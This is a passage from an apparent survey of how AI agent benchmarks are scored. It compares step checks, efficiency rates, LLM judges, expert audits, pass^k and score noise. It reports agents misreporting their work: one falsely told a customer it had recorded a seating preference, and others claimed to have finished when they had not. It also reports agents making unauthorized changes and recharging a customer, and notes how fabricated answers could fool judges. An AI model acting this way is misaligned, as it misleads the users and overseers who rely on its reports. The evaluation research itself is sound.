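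Banerjee and colleagues also had an auditor review 16 runs by hand without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. The auditor agreed with the checks on 14 runs and rejected two that the checks had passed. One was the constructed one-dollar transfer. In the other, the agent charged a customer again after the customer had asked only for a receipt. The sample is small and hand-picked, but both errors came from checks that were too lenient.

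### Counting the calls that helped

An agent can meet all of these requirements and still do a lot of unnecessary work. Cao and colleagues point out that most benchmarks score a success after 20 turns the same as a success after three, although long conversations make people more likely to give up. CAREFUL-Bench counts some of the excess separately. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was careful about making changes, but in the 200 basic conversations it made 459 reads beyond those in the recorded solutions.

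A count of calls cannot distinguish useful work from waste. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, try to do so with TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. Each task has an *evidence graph*, which links the facts and intermediate results that can support the answer. A call earns credit if it is the first to establish one of them, or if it prepares something that a credited call then uses. The *effective interaction rate* is

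credited calls / all calls

excluding the final submission. In one task that GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both solved, two of Sol's three calls produced new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek's fifteen. Their rates were therefore 67% and 13%.

The next table covers the 43 harder tasks, where an agent must work out something the instructions don't state, such as which country's holidays explain the working hours in a spreadsheet. Rates are averages over successful runs, and calls and tokens are averages over all runs.

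| Model | Tasks solved | Effective interaction rate | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 | 0.93 million |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 | 4.85 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 | 0.81 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 | 12.58 million |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved the same number of tasks, but Kimi used more than twice as many calls and five times as many tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest efficiency rate of the four models but solved fewer tasks than either, so efficiency scores are of little use without accuracy scores.

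Average rates can also mislead because models succeed on different tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore compared pairs of models on tasks both had solved. On 105 such tasks, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 16.4 calls and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 36.0.

An agent that rereads a blurred receipt to check the total earns no credit for the second reading. A low rate therefore does not prove waste, so it makes sense that the rate does not affect whether a run passes.

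Three people solved each task independently so the graphs would include different ways of finding the answer. The graphs contain 11,846 facts and results, about 62 per task. The whole project, including tests of 27 models, cost roughly $12,000, or about $63 per task.

### Valid routes that a check rejects

The main objection to grading steps is that benchmark designers cannot foresee every good way to do a task. The agent that found a phone number in an old message loses a quarter of its ToolSandbox score for this reason.

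CAREFUL-Bench has the same problem, even though it mostly forbids events instead of requiring them. Its check treats the recorded calls as the limit of what the user wanted. If the recorded solution moves a file with `mv`, an agent that copies the file to the new folder and deletes the original gets the same result but fails, because the recorded solution contains no deletion.

A case in CRM-Agent-Bench is less clear. One task requires a search for products that are *incompatible* with each other. GPT-5.5 searched for compatible ones instead, and the LLM judge accepted its reply. The agent may have found a valid alternative, or it may have given a plausible answer based on the wrong search. The judge could not see the search results, so its approval does not establish which happened.

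Defenders of step checks can reply that a benchmark can forbid harmful events without dictating how the agent does the task. SABench is the best evidence for this, since its lists of authorized changes leave the agent free to choose how it finds information and in what order it acts. SABench also tested a looser rule that allowed any extra change to an object the user had already authorized the agent to change. On clear tasks with at least one authorized change, 103 of the 148 unauthorized changes (70%) would still be violations, because they affected other objects. A similar rule in CAREFUL-Bench would let an agent move a file by copying it and deleting the original, but would still fail an agent that deleted a different file.

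Listing forbidden events is less reliable, because benchmark designers cannot foresee every harmful action. Banerjee and colleagues' one-dollar transfer passed because nobody had thought to protect those balances. A list of permitted changes catches unforeseen changes like this one, but it also fails some agents for harmless extras such as the comment on the ticket.

A benchmark that only prohibits actions cannot catch an agent that skips a step it should have taken, such as logging a payment or checking a customer's identity. The benchmark has to require such steps, which is fair when the company wants them done for their own sake. Requiring a search of the contact list is much harder to justify, because the user only cares that the message reaches the right person. TAE-Bench handles this kind of lookup better by giving credit to any call that finds the needed fact.

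An agent's breach of a written rule may not matter much. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for breaches of procedure in τ²-bench runs that had perfect scores. In 449 of the 723 breaches by Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibit but few customers would notice. In another 11, it did arithmetic without the required calculator, which could lead to a wrong charge. A benchmark that failed a run for any breach would treat both kinds the same, so a separate count for each rule is more useful to a company deciding whether to trust the agent.

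## Language models as judges and audits of their verdicts

Some results have no fixed form that a program can check. If Dana asks which of the shop's lamps would suit a small desk, a good recommendation and a bad one both leave the database unchanged. Answers to questions about today's news or weather change daily, so benchmark designers can't record them in advance. A program also can't easily tell whether an agent explained a refusal clearly. Benchmarks with tasks like these often use an LLM judge.

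A judge can use only the evidence in its prompt. The table compares ToolBench's judge, ToolEval, with the judges of LiveMCPBench, MCP-Atlas and VitaBench. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to tools. An MCP *server* is a program that offers one or more tools.

| Judge | What it reads | What it cannot see | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEval | The request and the agent's run | A correct answer to compare with | Pass or fail, or the better of two runs |
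| LiveMCPBench | The request, a list of key points, the tool descriptions, the agent's calls and its final response | The files or data the agent leaves behind | Success or failure |
| MCP-Atlas | One expected claim and the agent's final answer | The request, the calls and their results | A score for each claim, with a pass at an average of 0.75 |
| VitaBench | The user's full instructions, a checklist, and ten steps of the run at a time | The rest of the run | A pass only if the run meets every item |

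### ToolEval's pass rate and win rate

*ToolLLM* (2023), the paper behind ToolBench, uses ChatGPT as the judge. Its *pass rate* is the share of requests that an agent completes within a limited budget. The judge gives at least four verdicts on each run, and the majority decides.

The *win rate* comes from comparing two runs on the same request. A run that passed beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, the judge weighs six criteria, including how complete and accurate the answer is. One criterion favours the agent that tried more potentially useful functions. Even experts often disagreed about which run was better. Some preferred a quick answer from a few calls, while others wanted the agent to cross-check.

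The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons, but these figures did not show a problem with unsolvable tasks. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *StableToolBench* that the judge also decided whether each task was solvable, and that an unsolvable task counted as a pass whatever the agent answered. They ran GPT-3.5 six times on the same 200 requests, three times with step-by-step reasoning and three times with a search method that can go back and try another path.

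| Method | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged to solve the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 23 to 40 | 16 to 20 | 31.5% to 37.5% |
| Search | 54 to 68 | 17 to 22 | 46.5% to 55.0% |

The search method solved hardly any more tasks, although its pass rate was much higher. Most of the difference in pass rate arose because the judge labelled more of the same tasks unsolvable when it graded the search runs.

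Guo and colleagues had three language models vote on which of ToolBench's 1,100 test requests were solvable, and kept 765. They also replaced the GPT-3.5 judge with GPT-4 Turbo. *AnyTool* (2024) supports this change, reporting that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators 96.5% of the time on a set of ToolBench requests, while GPT-3.5 agreed only 73.9% of the time. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that pass rates depended heavily on which version of GPT was the judge.

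*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) later trained a judge for the same kind of task that uses even less information. It is given only the request and the agent's answer, and decides whether the answer completes the request. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators with 88.3% accuracy, but it cannot distinguish facts the agent looked up from ones it made up.

### Key points in LiveMCPBench

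*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools from 70 servers. Many tasks require current information, such as news or share prices. The judge receives a list of *key points*, the subtasks or conditions that a successful run must satisfy. It is also instructed to fail an agent that supplies information from memory when it should have used a tool.

People wrote and checked the key points used in the paper, but a language model can also generate them from the request. One task asks for a PDF report on reading trends, with a word cloud. The generated points restate the request, including the file's name and folder. The human-written points describe a method, which is to write a Word document and convert it to PDF. A judge that applied the human-written points literally could fail an agent that made the PDF directly. This may help explain why most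 of the judges Mo and colleagues tested agreed with people more often when using generated points.

DeepSeek-V3, the default judge, agreed with people on 79% of runs by two Claude models. It mistakenly passed one run because the agent had created the required file, even though the agent never obtained the information that belonged in it.

Mo and colleagues attribute 45% of the judge's errors to cases like this, in which the agent wrongly assumed it had finished or had information it lacked, and the judge accepted the assumption. The agreement rate implies 40 errors in 190 runs, so about 18 runs, or 9% of the total, were such cases. The paper also reports that invented tool calls or results caused disagreements in 1.6% of runs. That is only three runs, so the figure excludes most of the false completions that misled the judge.

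The choice of judge affected the scores more than the ranking. When Qwen2.5-72B graded the same runs, the order of the twelve agents hardly changed, but GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 44% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best agent, lost only one point. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable.

### Scoring by claims in MCP-Atlas

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, break each correct answer into separate factual claims. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools. The judge scores every claim in a separate request, giving 1 if the answer covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. The average is the run's *coverage*:

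coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

and the run passes if coverage is at least 0.75.

In one task, the user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper about advertising controls, plus the date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate. The five claims cover the paper's title, its abstract, the tie at 15%, the three starting dates and the three localities. The rules would probably give four possible answers the scores below.

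| What the agent reports | Title | Abstract | Tie | Dates | Localities | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the localities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8, pass |
| The paper and only one of the campaigns | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7, fail |
| Only the paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4, fail |
| Everything, plus an invented finding from the paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0, pass |

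The first agent passes without answering part of the question. The last one passes because the judge checks for the expected facts and isn't told to penalize false additions. Since the judge isn't shown the tool calls, it would also pass an agent that recited the abstract from memory. But the agent can find the facts by any method, which avoids the main objection to grading steps.

The judge accepts numbers within 5% of the expected value, although its instructions require more precision where the subject needs it. A 5% error matters less in an estimate of a city's population than in the amount of a refund.

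Bandi and colleagues scored 20 models with each of three judges. As judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed an average of 65.4% of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.9% and GPT-5.4 passed 62.3%. Each model's three scores differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Under the Gemini judge, Muse Spark led in May 2026 with 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 78.2%. Opus 4.7 came third with GPT-5.4 as judge and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6, so the order near the top depends partly on the judge.

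Agreement among the three judges is weak evidence that they are right, because all of them are given the same limited information. A fabricated answer that contains the expected facts would probably pass all three. MCP-Atlas uses a language model to read whole runs, but only to diagnose runs that have already failed, so this step cannot catch a run that was wrongly passed.

### VitaBench's rubrics

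*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat team, 2025) gives its judge much more information about what the agent did. The team wrote a *rubric* for each task, a checklist of small requirements such as "restaurant within 500m". In one task, a three-generation family is about to board a cruise ship. The agent has to find a suitable restaurant near the port, book a table for six, have a walking cane delivered there and buy a train ticket for an aunt.

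Runs like this are long, so the judge reads ten steps at a time, with two steps of overlap, and updates the checklist as it goes. According to the paper, a satisfied item stays marked permanently, but the judge's instructions let it remove the mark if the agent later undoes the work. The rule in the instructions is better, since an agent might book the right table and then cancel it.

In one run of the cruise task, the customer wanted a table near the accessible path. The agent booked a table and told the customer that it had noted this preference. The booking call contained the restaurant, time, number of guests and customer's ID, but not the seating preference. A judge that read only the messages would have accepted the agent's claim. VitaBench's judge also reads the call, so it can detect the omission if the rubric has an item about seating.

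The LongCat team measured how much the checklist helps by comparing four versions of the judge with human verdicts on runs by one model, GLM-4.5. On Cohen's κ, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the judge has | Runs passed | Agreement with people | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, ten steps at a time | 20% | 95% | 0.83 |
| Rubric, whole run at once | 19% | 90% | 0.60 |
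| No rubric, ten steps at a time | 91% | 22% | 0.02 |
| No rubric, whole run at once | 82% | 32% | 0.07 |

Without a rubric, the judge passed nearly everything. People passed only about a fifth of the runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them about 80% of the time, which makes the 95% agreement less impressive. The κ of 0.83 accounts for this and is still high, but it comes from runs by a single agent.

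*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubrics for new tasks in which agents have to learn a user's changing preferences. The judge now assesses the agent's final action as well as the whole run.

### The audit of 496 runs

Most of these agreement rates come from the people who built the judges. In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published an outside check of four benchmarks, two scored by judges and two scored mainly by programs. Three experts read the full record of each run and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The work took 89 hours, or about eleven minutes per run.

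| Benchmark | Main grader | Agent | Runs read | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Program | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL | Program | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

"Wrong" here means that the experts disagreed with the official verdict. LiveMCPBench's judge did worst, but MCP-Atlas's judge did somewhat better than BFCL's program, so the audit doesn't suggest that programs are always more accurate than judges. The error rates for MCP-Atlas and τ²-bench are too close to rank with about a hundred runs each.

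Eight of the eleven errors in τ²-bench were runs wrongly marked as failures. In one of them, the customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added the two remaining reservations, at $402 and $306, and answered $708. All five expected calls and the final database were correct. The run failed because the required text was "1628", a total that included flights the customer had asked to cancel.

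The audit's example of a wrong pass is less clear. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred them to a human without making the returns. The run passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. If the shop's rules prohibited the returns, the transfer may have been correct. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't discuss the rules, so it's hard to tell whether the agent failed or the experts overlooked something.

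A closer review of BFCL covered 50 multi-turn conversations, 25 of which had failed. In 20 of the failures, the final state did not match the expected one. Some of these agents had left work undone, while others had failed over punctuation or fields that didn't matter to the task.

These error rates may not apply to other agents. The audit used one agent per benchmark, and an agent that often falsely claims success will mislead a judge more than one that rarely does. Vaghasiya and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the 200 BFCL runs or the 89 from MCP-Atlas. They label the 112 τ²-bench runs "retail", but their example of a run wrongly marked as a failure concerns flights, which belong to the airline tasks, so either the example comes from outside those runs or the label is wrong. They also offer a rival benchmark, which gives them some interest in finding fault with existing ones.

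### Running LiveMCPBench 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the same LiveMCPBench setup 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The 18.9-point gap between the best and worst runs is larger than many of the differences between models on leaderboards.

This setup used the default scorer in OpenBench, a software package for running benchmarks, instead of the original paper's judge. The scorer has a language model write new key points for every task in every run, and uses the human-written ones only if that fails, so the same behaviour can face stricter requirements in one run than in the next. GPT-4.1 Mini then makes the decision instead of DeepSeek-V3. These differences may partly explain why the audit found 69% agreement with people, against 79% in the original paper, though the agents were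 also different.

The 18.9-point range may reflect differences in the agent's work as well as the judge's inconsistency, because the agent started again each time and may have chosen different tools or received different search results. The range is about as wide as expected if every task had an independent 69% chance of passing in each run. It would have been much narrower if most tasks had passed or failed consistently. Many verdicts must therefore have changed between runs, unless a problem such as a service outage affected whole runs at once.

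To find out how much of this comes from the judge, a researcher could save one set of runs and score it repeatedly, first with the same key points every time and then with new ones every time. Vaghasiya and colleagues recognise that this would separate the causes, but didn't do it.

### State checks before a judge

As a remedy, Vaghasiya and colleagues propose checking the state first and using a judge only for what a program can't decide, as their benchmark Tool-Veritas does. After each turn, a program checks facts such as whether a file exists or a calendar has a new event. If a required check fails, the run fails, and no judge can overrule that result, however convincing the agent's message. If the checks pass, a judge may assess things like whether the agent followed the policy and confirmed its work clearly.

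Tool-Veritas also lets an agent correct a failed call before the turn ends. It records these repairs separately from first-time successes, so a developer can see whether an agent gets calls right immediately or makes mistakes and recovers.

The experts agreed with Tool-Veritas on 401 of 420 verdicts, or 95.5%, for six models on 70 tasks. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts would have passed. The agreement rate is higher than for any of the four audited benchmarks, but the comparison is not controlled, because the tasks and most of the models were different. Tasks with easily checked results will produce high agreement under almost any sensible grader.

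The results also provide little evidence about the judge's part in the method. The programs passed 348 runs and the final verdict passed 346, so the judge can have rejected only two of those. Almost all of the agreement therefore comes from state checks. A better test would apply Tool-Veritas's method and an ordinary judge to the same runs, including many in which the quality of the conversation decides the outcome.

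Other benchmarks also mix the two methods, including *MCP-Bench* (2025), which combines rule-based checks with a judge's scores. State checks are most useful when an agent is supposed to change something. They would have done little to prevent LiveMCPBench's wrong pass, because the file existed and the problem was its contents. For such tasks, Mo and colleagues suggest that the judge take one requirement at a time and find evidence for it in the raw tool results. This would combine MCP-Atlas's practice of judging claims separately with VitaBench's practice of showing the judge the tool calls and results. It would also help with errors like the one in ToolTurns, where the judge called correct figures fabricated because it lacked an earlier tool result.

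## Repeated runs and score noise

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's score would change from run to run, because the agent does not behave the same way every time. Given the same request twice, it may cancel Dana's lamp order in one run and her kettle order in the other. Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is and how far to trust a difference between two scores.

### Succeeding every time or at least once

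For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. An older measure from tests of code writing, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose an agent cancels the right order in three of four attempts:

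| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

Four attempts form six pairs. Both attempts succeed in three of the pairs, so pass^2 is 3/6. At least one attempt succeeds in every pair, so pass@2 is 1.

Raising the success rate to the power k is a simpler way to calculate pass^k, and it is correct if the rate is the agent's true rate. Anthropic does this in an example where an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the results are too high on average when the rate is observed in only a few attempts. If testers ran this agent four times on each of many such tasks, the simpler method would average 52% for pass^3, while the formula with C(c, k) would average the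 correct 42%.

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has an average success rate and a pass^4 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task has the same average, but its pass^4 is about 6%.

### Results from 2024 and 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time, while its success on others depended heavily on luck.

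Few developers publish pass^k for newer models. In τ-Knowledge's simulated bank, GPT-5.5 had a pass^4 of 20.6%, little more than half its average score. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, reports results from three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass^3 of 31.2% and a pass@3 of 54.2%. It therefore succeeded every time on 15 tasks, sometimes on 11 and never on 22. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's two figures were equal, so each task had the same result on all three attempts.

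Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. They measure *outcome consistency* as

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t. A task that the agent always passes or always fails counts as 1, and one that it passes half the time counts as 0. Their overall reliability score also covers stability under rewording and technical faults, and how well an agent predicts its own success. They conclude that two years of rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

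The airline results for two OpenAI models come from pages of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The percentages on these pages are consistent with three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. The last two columns of this table follow from those percentages if each task was run three times.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | pass^3 |
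|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 46% or 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 69% or 73% |

GPT-5.5 is only slightly more consistent than GPT-5.2 by Princeton's measure, yet it succeeded in all three runs on about six more tasks. The measure doesn't reflect this improvement because it gives full credit for tasks an agent fails every time. GPT-5.2 failed seven or eight tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 failed two or three. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that is independent of accuracy because predictable failures are easier to manage. But a customer whose request always fails gains nothing from that predictability, so pass^k is closer to what a shop needs.

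### When a business needs consistency

If a shop's agent serves 1,000 customers a day and succeeds 90% of the time, about 100 conversations go wrong each day, whatever its pass^k. But pass^k helps show whether the failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request. An agent that always fails on the same few kinds has a high pass^k relative to its success rate, and the shop can send those requests to its staff. If the failures are random, the shop can't tell which conversations to check.

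Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable when they act alone than when a person approves their work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended. Anthropic likewise recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, and pass@k for tools where one success is enough.

A coding agent often fits the second description, because it can run a program's tests, discard a failed attempt and try again. Retrying works only if something detects the failure and the failed attempt does no lasting harm. If an agent cancels Dana's kettle order by mistake, the error may go unnoticed and do lasting harm. Yao and colleagues left out methods that let an agent reflect on a failure and start over, because a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

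The two measures can also differ on how much a model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. Its success rate on banking tasks rose from 48% to 62%. Across all the business areas, however, the two versions did not differ significantly on pass@5 and were almost equal on pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more consistently at tasks it could already solve occasionally. That would matter a great deal to a bank's customers, but pass@20 would hardly show it.

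### Repeating and rewording BFCL's requests

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured how much scores vary on 150 of BFCL's single-turn tasks. They ran three models ten times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. They then made four harmless changes to the requests, with five runs of each:

- They removed extra spaces and line breaks.
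- They added an instruction at the start to use the tools when needed.
- They put neutral labels around the request.
- They added an instruction at the end to answer with a function call.

The last two columns of the table convert the audit's standard deviations into the share of individual results that differed between two runs.

| Model | Tasks that changed result in ten repeats | Average score across rewordings | Results that differed, same wording | Results that differed, two wordings |
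|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 71% to 73% | 0.1% | 0.9% to 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 82% | 1.0% | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.7% | 80% to 82% | 1.2% | 2.7% to 4.4% |

Repeating the runs changed the result of one task for the smallest model, three for the larger Llama and four for Gemini. Rewording changed which tasks passed but hardly changed the averages, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

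Chen and colleagues report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repetition. This comparison is misleading because it uses the spread of individual results for rewording but the spread of 150-task averages for repetition, and averages vary less. When both are measured the same way, rewording still had a clear effect on the smaller Llama and on Gemini. For the larger Llama, it made about as much difference as running the same request again.

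In other studies, too, a stable average can hide changes in which tasks an agent passes. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. GPT-5.5 scores 1.000 on the airline tasks, so its average did not fall, but it may have passed different tasks.

The low variation between repeats applies only to single requests. In a longer task, an early difference can change everything that follows. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of the same agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16, although the standard deviation of the overall score was less than one point out of 100.

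### Where the variation comes from

A tester can separate the main sources by changing one thing at a time.

| Source | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Agent | Repeat tasks that have no simulated user |
| Simulated user | Keep the agent and change the model that plays the user |
| Judge | Grade the same saved runs several times |
| Wording | Reword each request and compare results task by task |
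| Choice of tasks | See how much success rates differ between tasks |

An agent's results can vary between runs even at temperature 0. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to causes such as rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic, which can depend on how busy the servers are. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software faults without a simulated user. Scores from single passes through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

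A simulated user adds its own randomness. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 but the simulated customer's to 1, so the same request was worded differently each time. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many models, reports in *τ²-Bench: Airline* that GPT-4o mini refused a forbidden cancellation in one run and granted it in another. Either the agent's randomness or the customer's wording could have caused the difference. OpenRouter always uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, because changing that model shifts the scores. Results also differ when people play the customer.

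Judges seem to add less variation to scores than differences between runs do, at least where researchers have separated the two. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, had judges grade the same runs repeatedly. Differences between runs were the largest source of variation, accounting for 40% to 80% of it on the measures that used a judge. In *AgentLens*, checks of whether the agent had finished the work accounted for about 60% of the variation in the overall score. The LiveMCPBench reruns by Vaghasiya and colleagues did not separate the judge's share from the agent's.

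### What a 50-task score can support

The choice of tasks matters whenever a score is supposed to represent more than the tasks in the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones and write the variance of a score as

variance = v/M + q/(N × M)

where M is the number of tasks and N the number of runs of each. The term v is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on one task. With a single run of each task, the formula reduces to P(1 − P)/M, where P is the overall success rate. For an agent that scores 70% on 50 tasks, the standard error, or typical distance from the true rate, is

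√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The 95% range runs from about 57% to 83%.

Repeated runs reduce only the second term. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance on half the tasks and a 45% chance on the other half:

| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 tasks, four runs each | 200 | 4.5 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
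| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 3.2 points |

Two hundred different tasks are better than 50 tasks repeated any number of times. Treating repeats as if they were new tasks makes a score look far too precise. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this mistake reduced the estimated standard error from 7.3 points to 2.5. Repeats are enough for someone who only wants to know how an agent does on the tasks tested.

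When two models each score around 70% on one run of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. A reader who has only the two scores needs a gap of about 18 points to be confident that one model is better.

Results for each task allow a finer comparison, because tasks that both models pass or both fail don't show which is better. Suppose the models differ on ten tasks and the better one wins nine of them. The gap is 16 points, and equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. A split of eight to two gives a gap of 12 points, but equally good models would produce one at least that uneven 11% of the time. With one run each, a gap of less than 12 points can never be significant at the usual 5% threshold. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) extends these paired comparisons to repeated runs to find individual tasks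 on which an agent has become more or less consistent.

Most leaderboard gaps are much smaller. On November 20, 2026, the top 50 entries in OpenRouter's airline ranking ranged from 73.9% to 80.0%, a difference of about three tasks. OpenRouter reports standard deviations between runs for some of these entries, and they range from 0.8 to 4.3 points. The order of these entries is weak evidence about which model would serve an airline best. Even the 19-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is slightly too small to separate the two models on average scores alone, since 26 tasks would require a gap of about 22 points. Their results on each task might well be enough to separate them.

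Small tests are still useful for finding large effects. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks when developing an agent, because early changes often make an obvious difference. It suggests adding more tasks as the improvements get smaller.

A model's score also depends on the software that runs the agent loop, so adding tasks cannot remove all the uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) rated how reliably 22 benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks, rank agents on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model plus its software, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because most benchmarks had been run with only two or three kinds of software. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise those scores by at most 0.10.

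The high reliability for complete systems is compatible with a large sampling error because leaderboards include both weak and strong systems. Fifty tasks are enough to rank a system that scores 60% above one that scores 20%, but not to decide between systems that score 58% and 59%.
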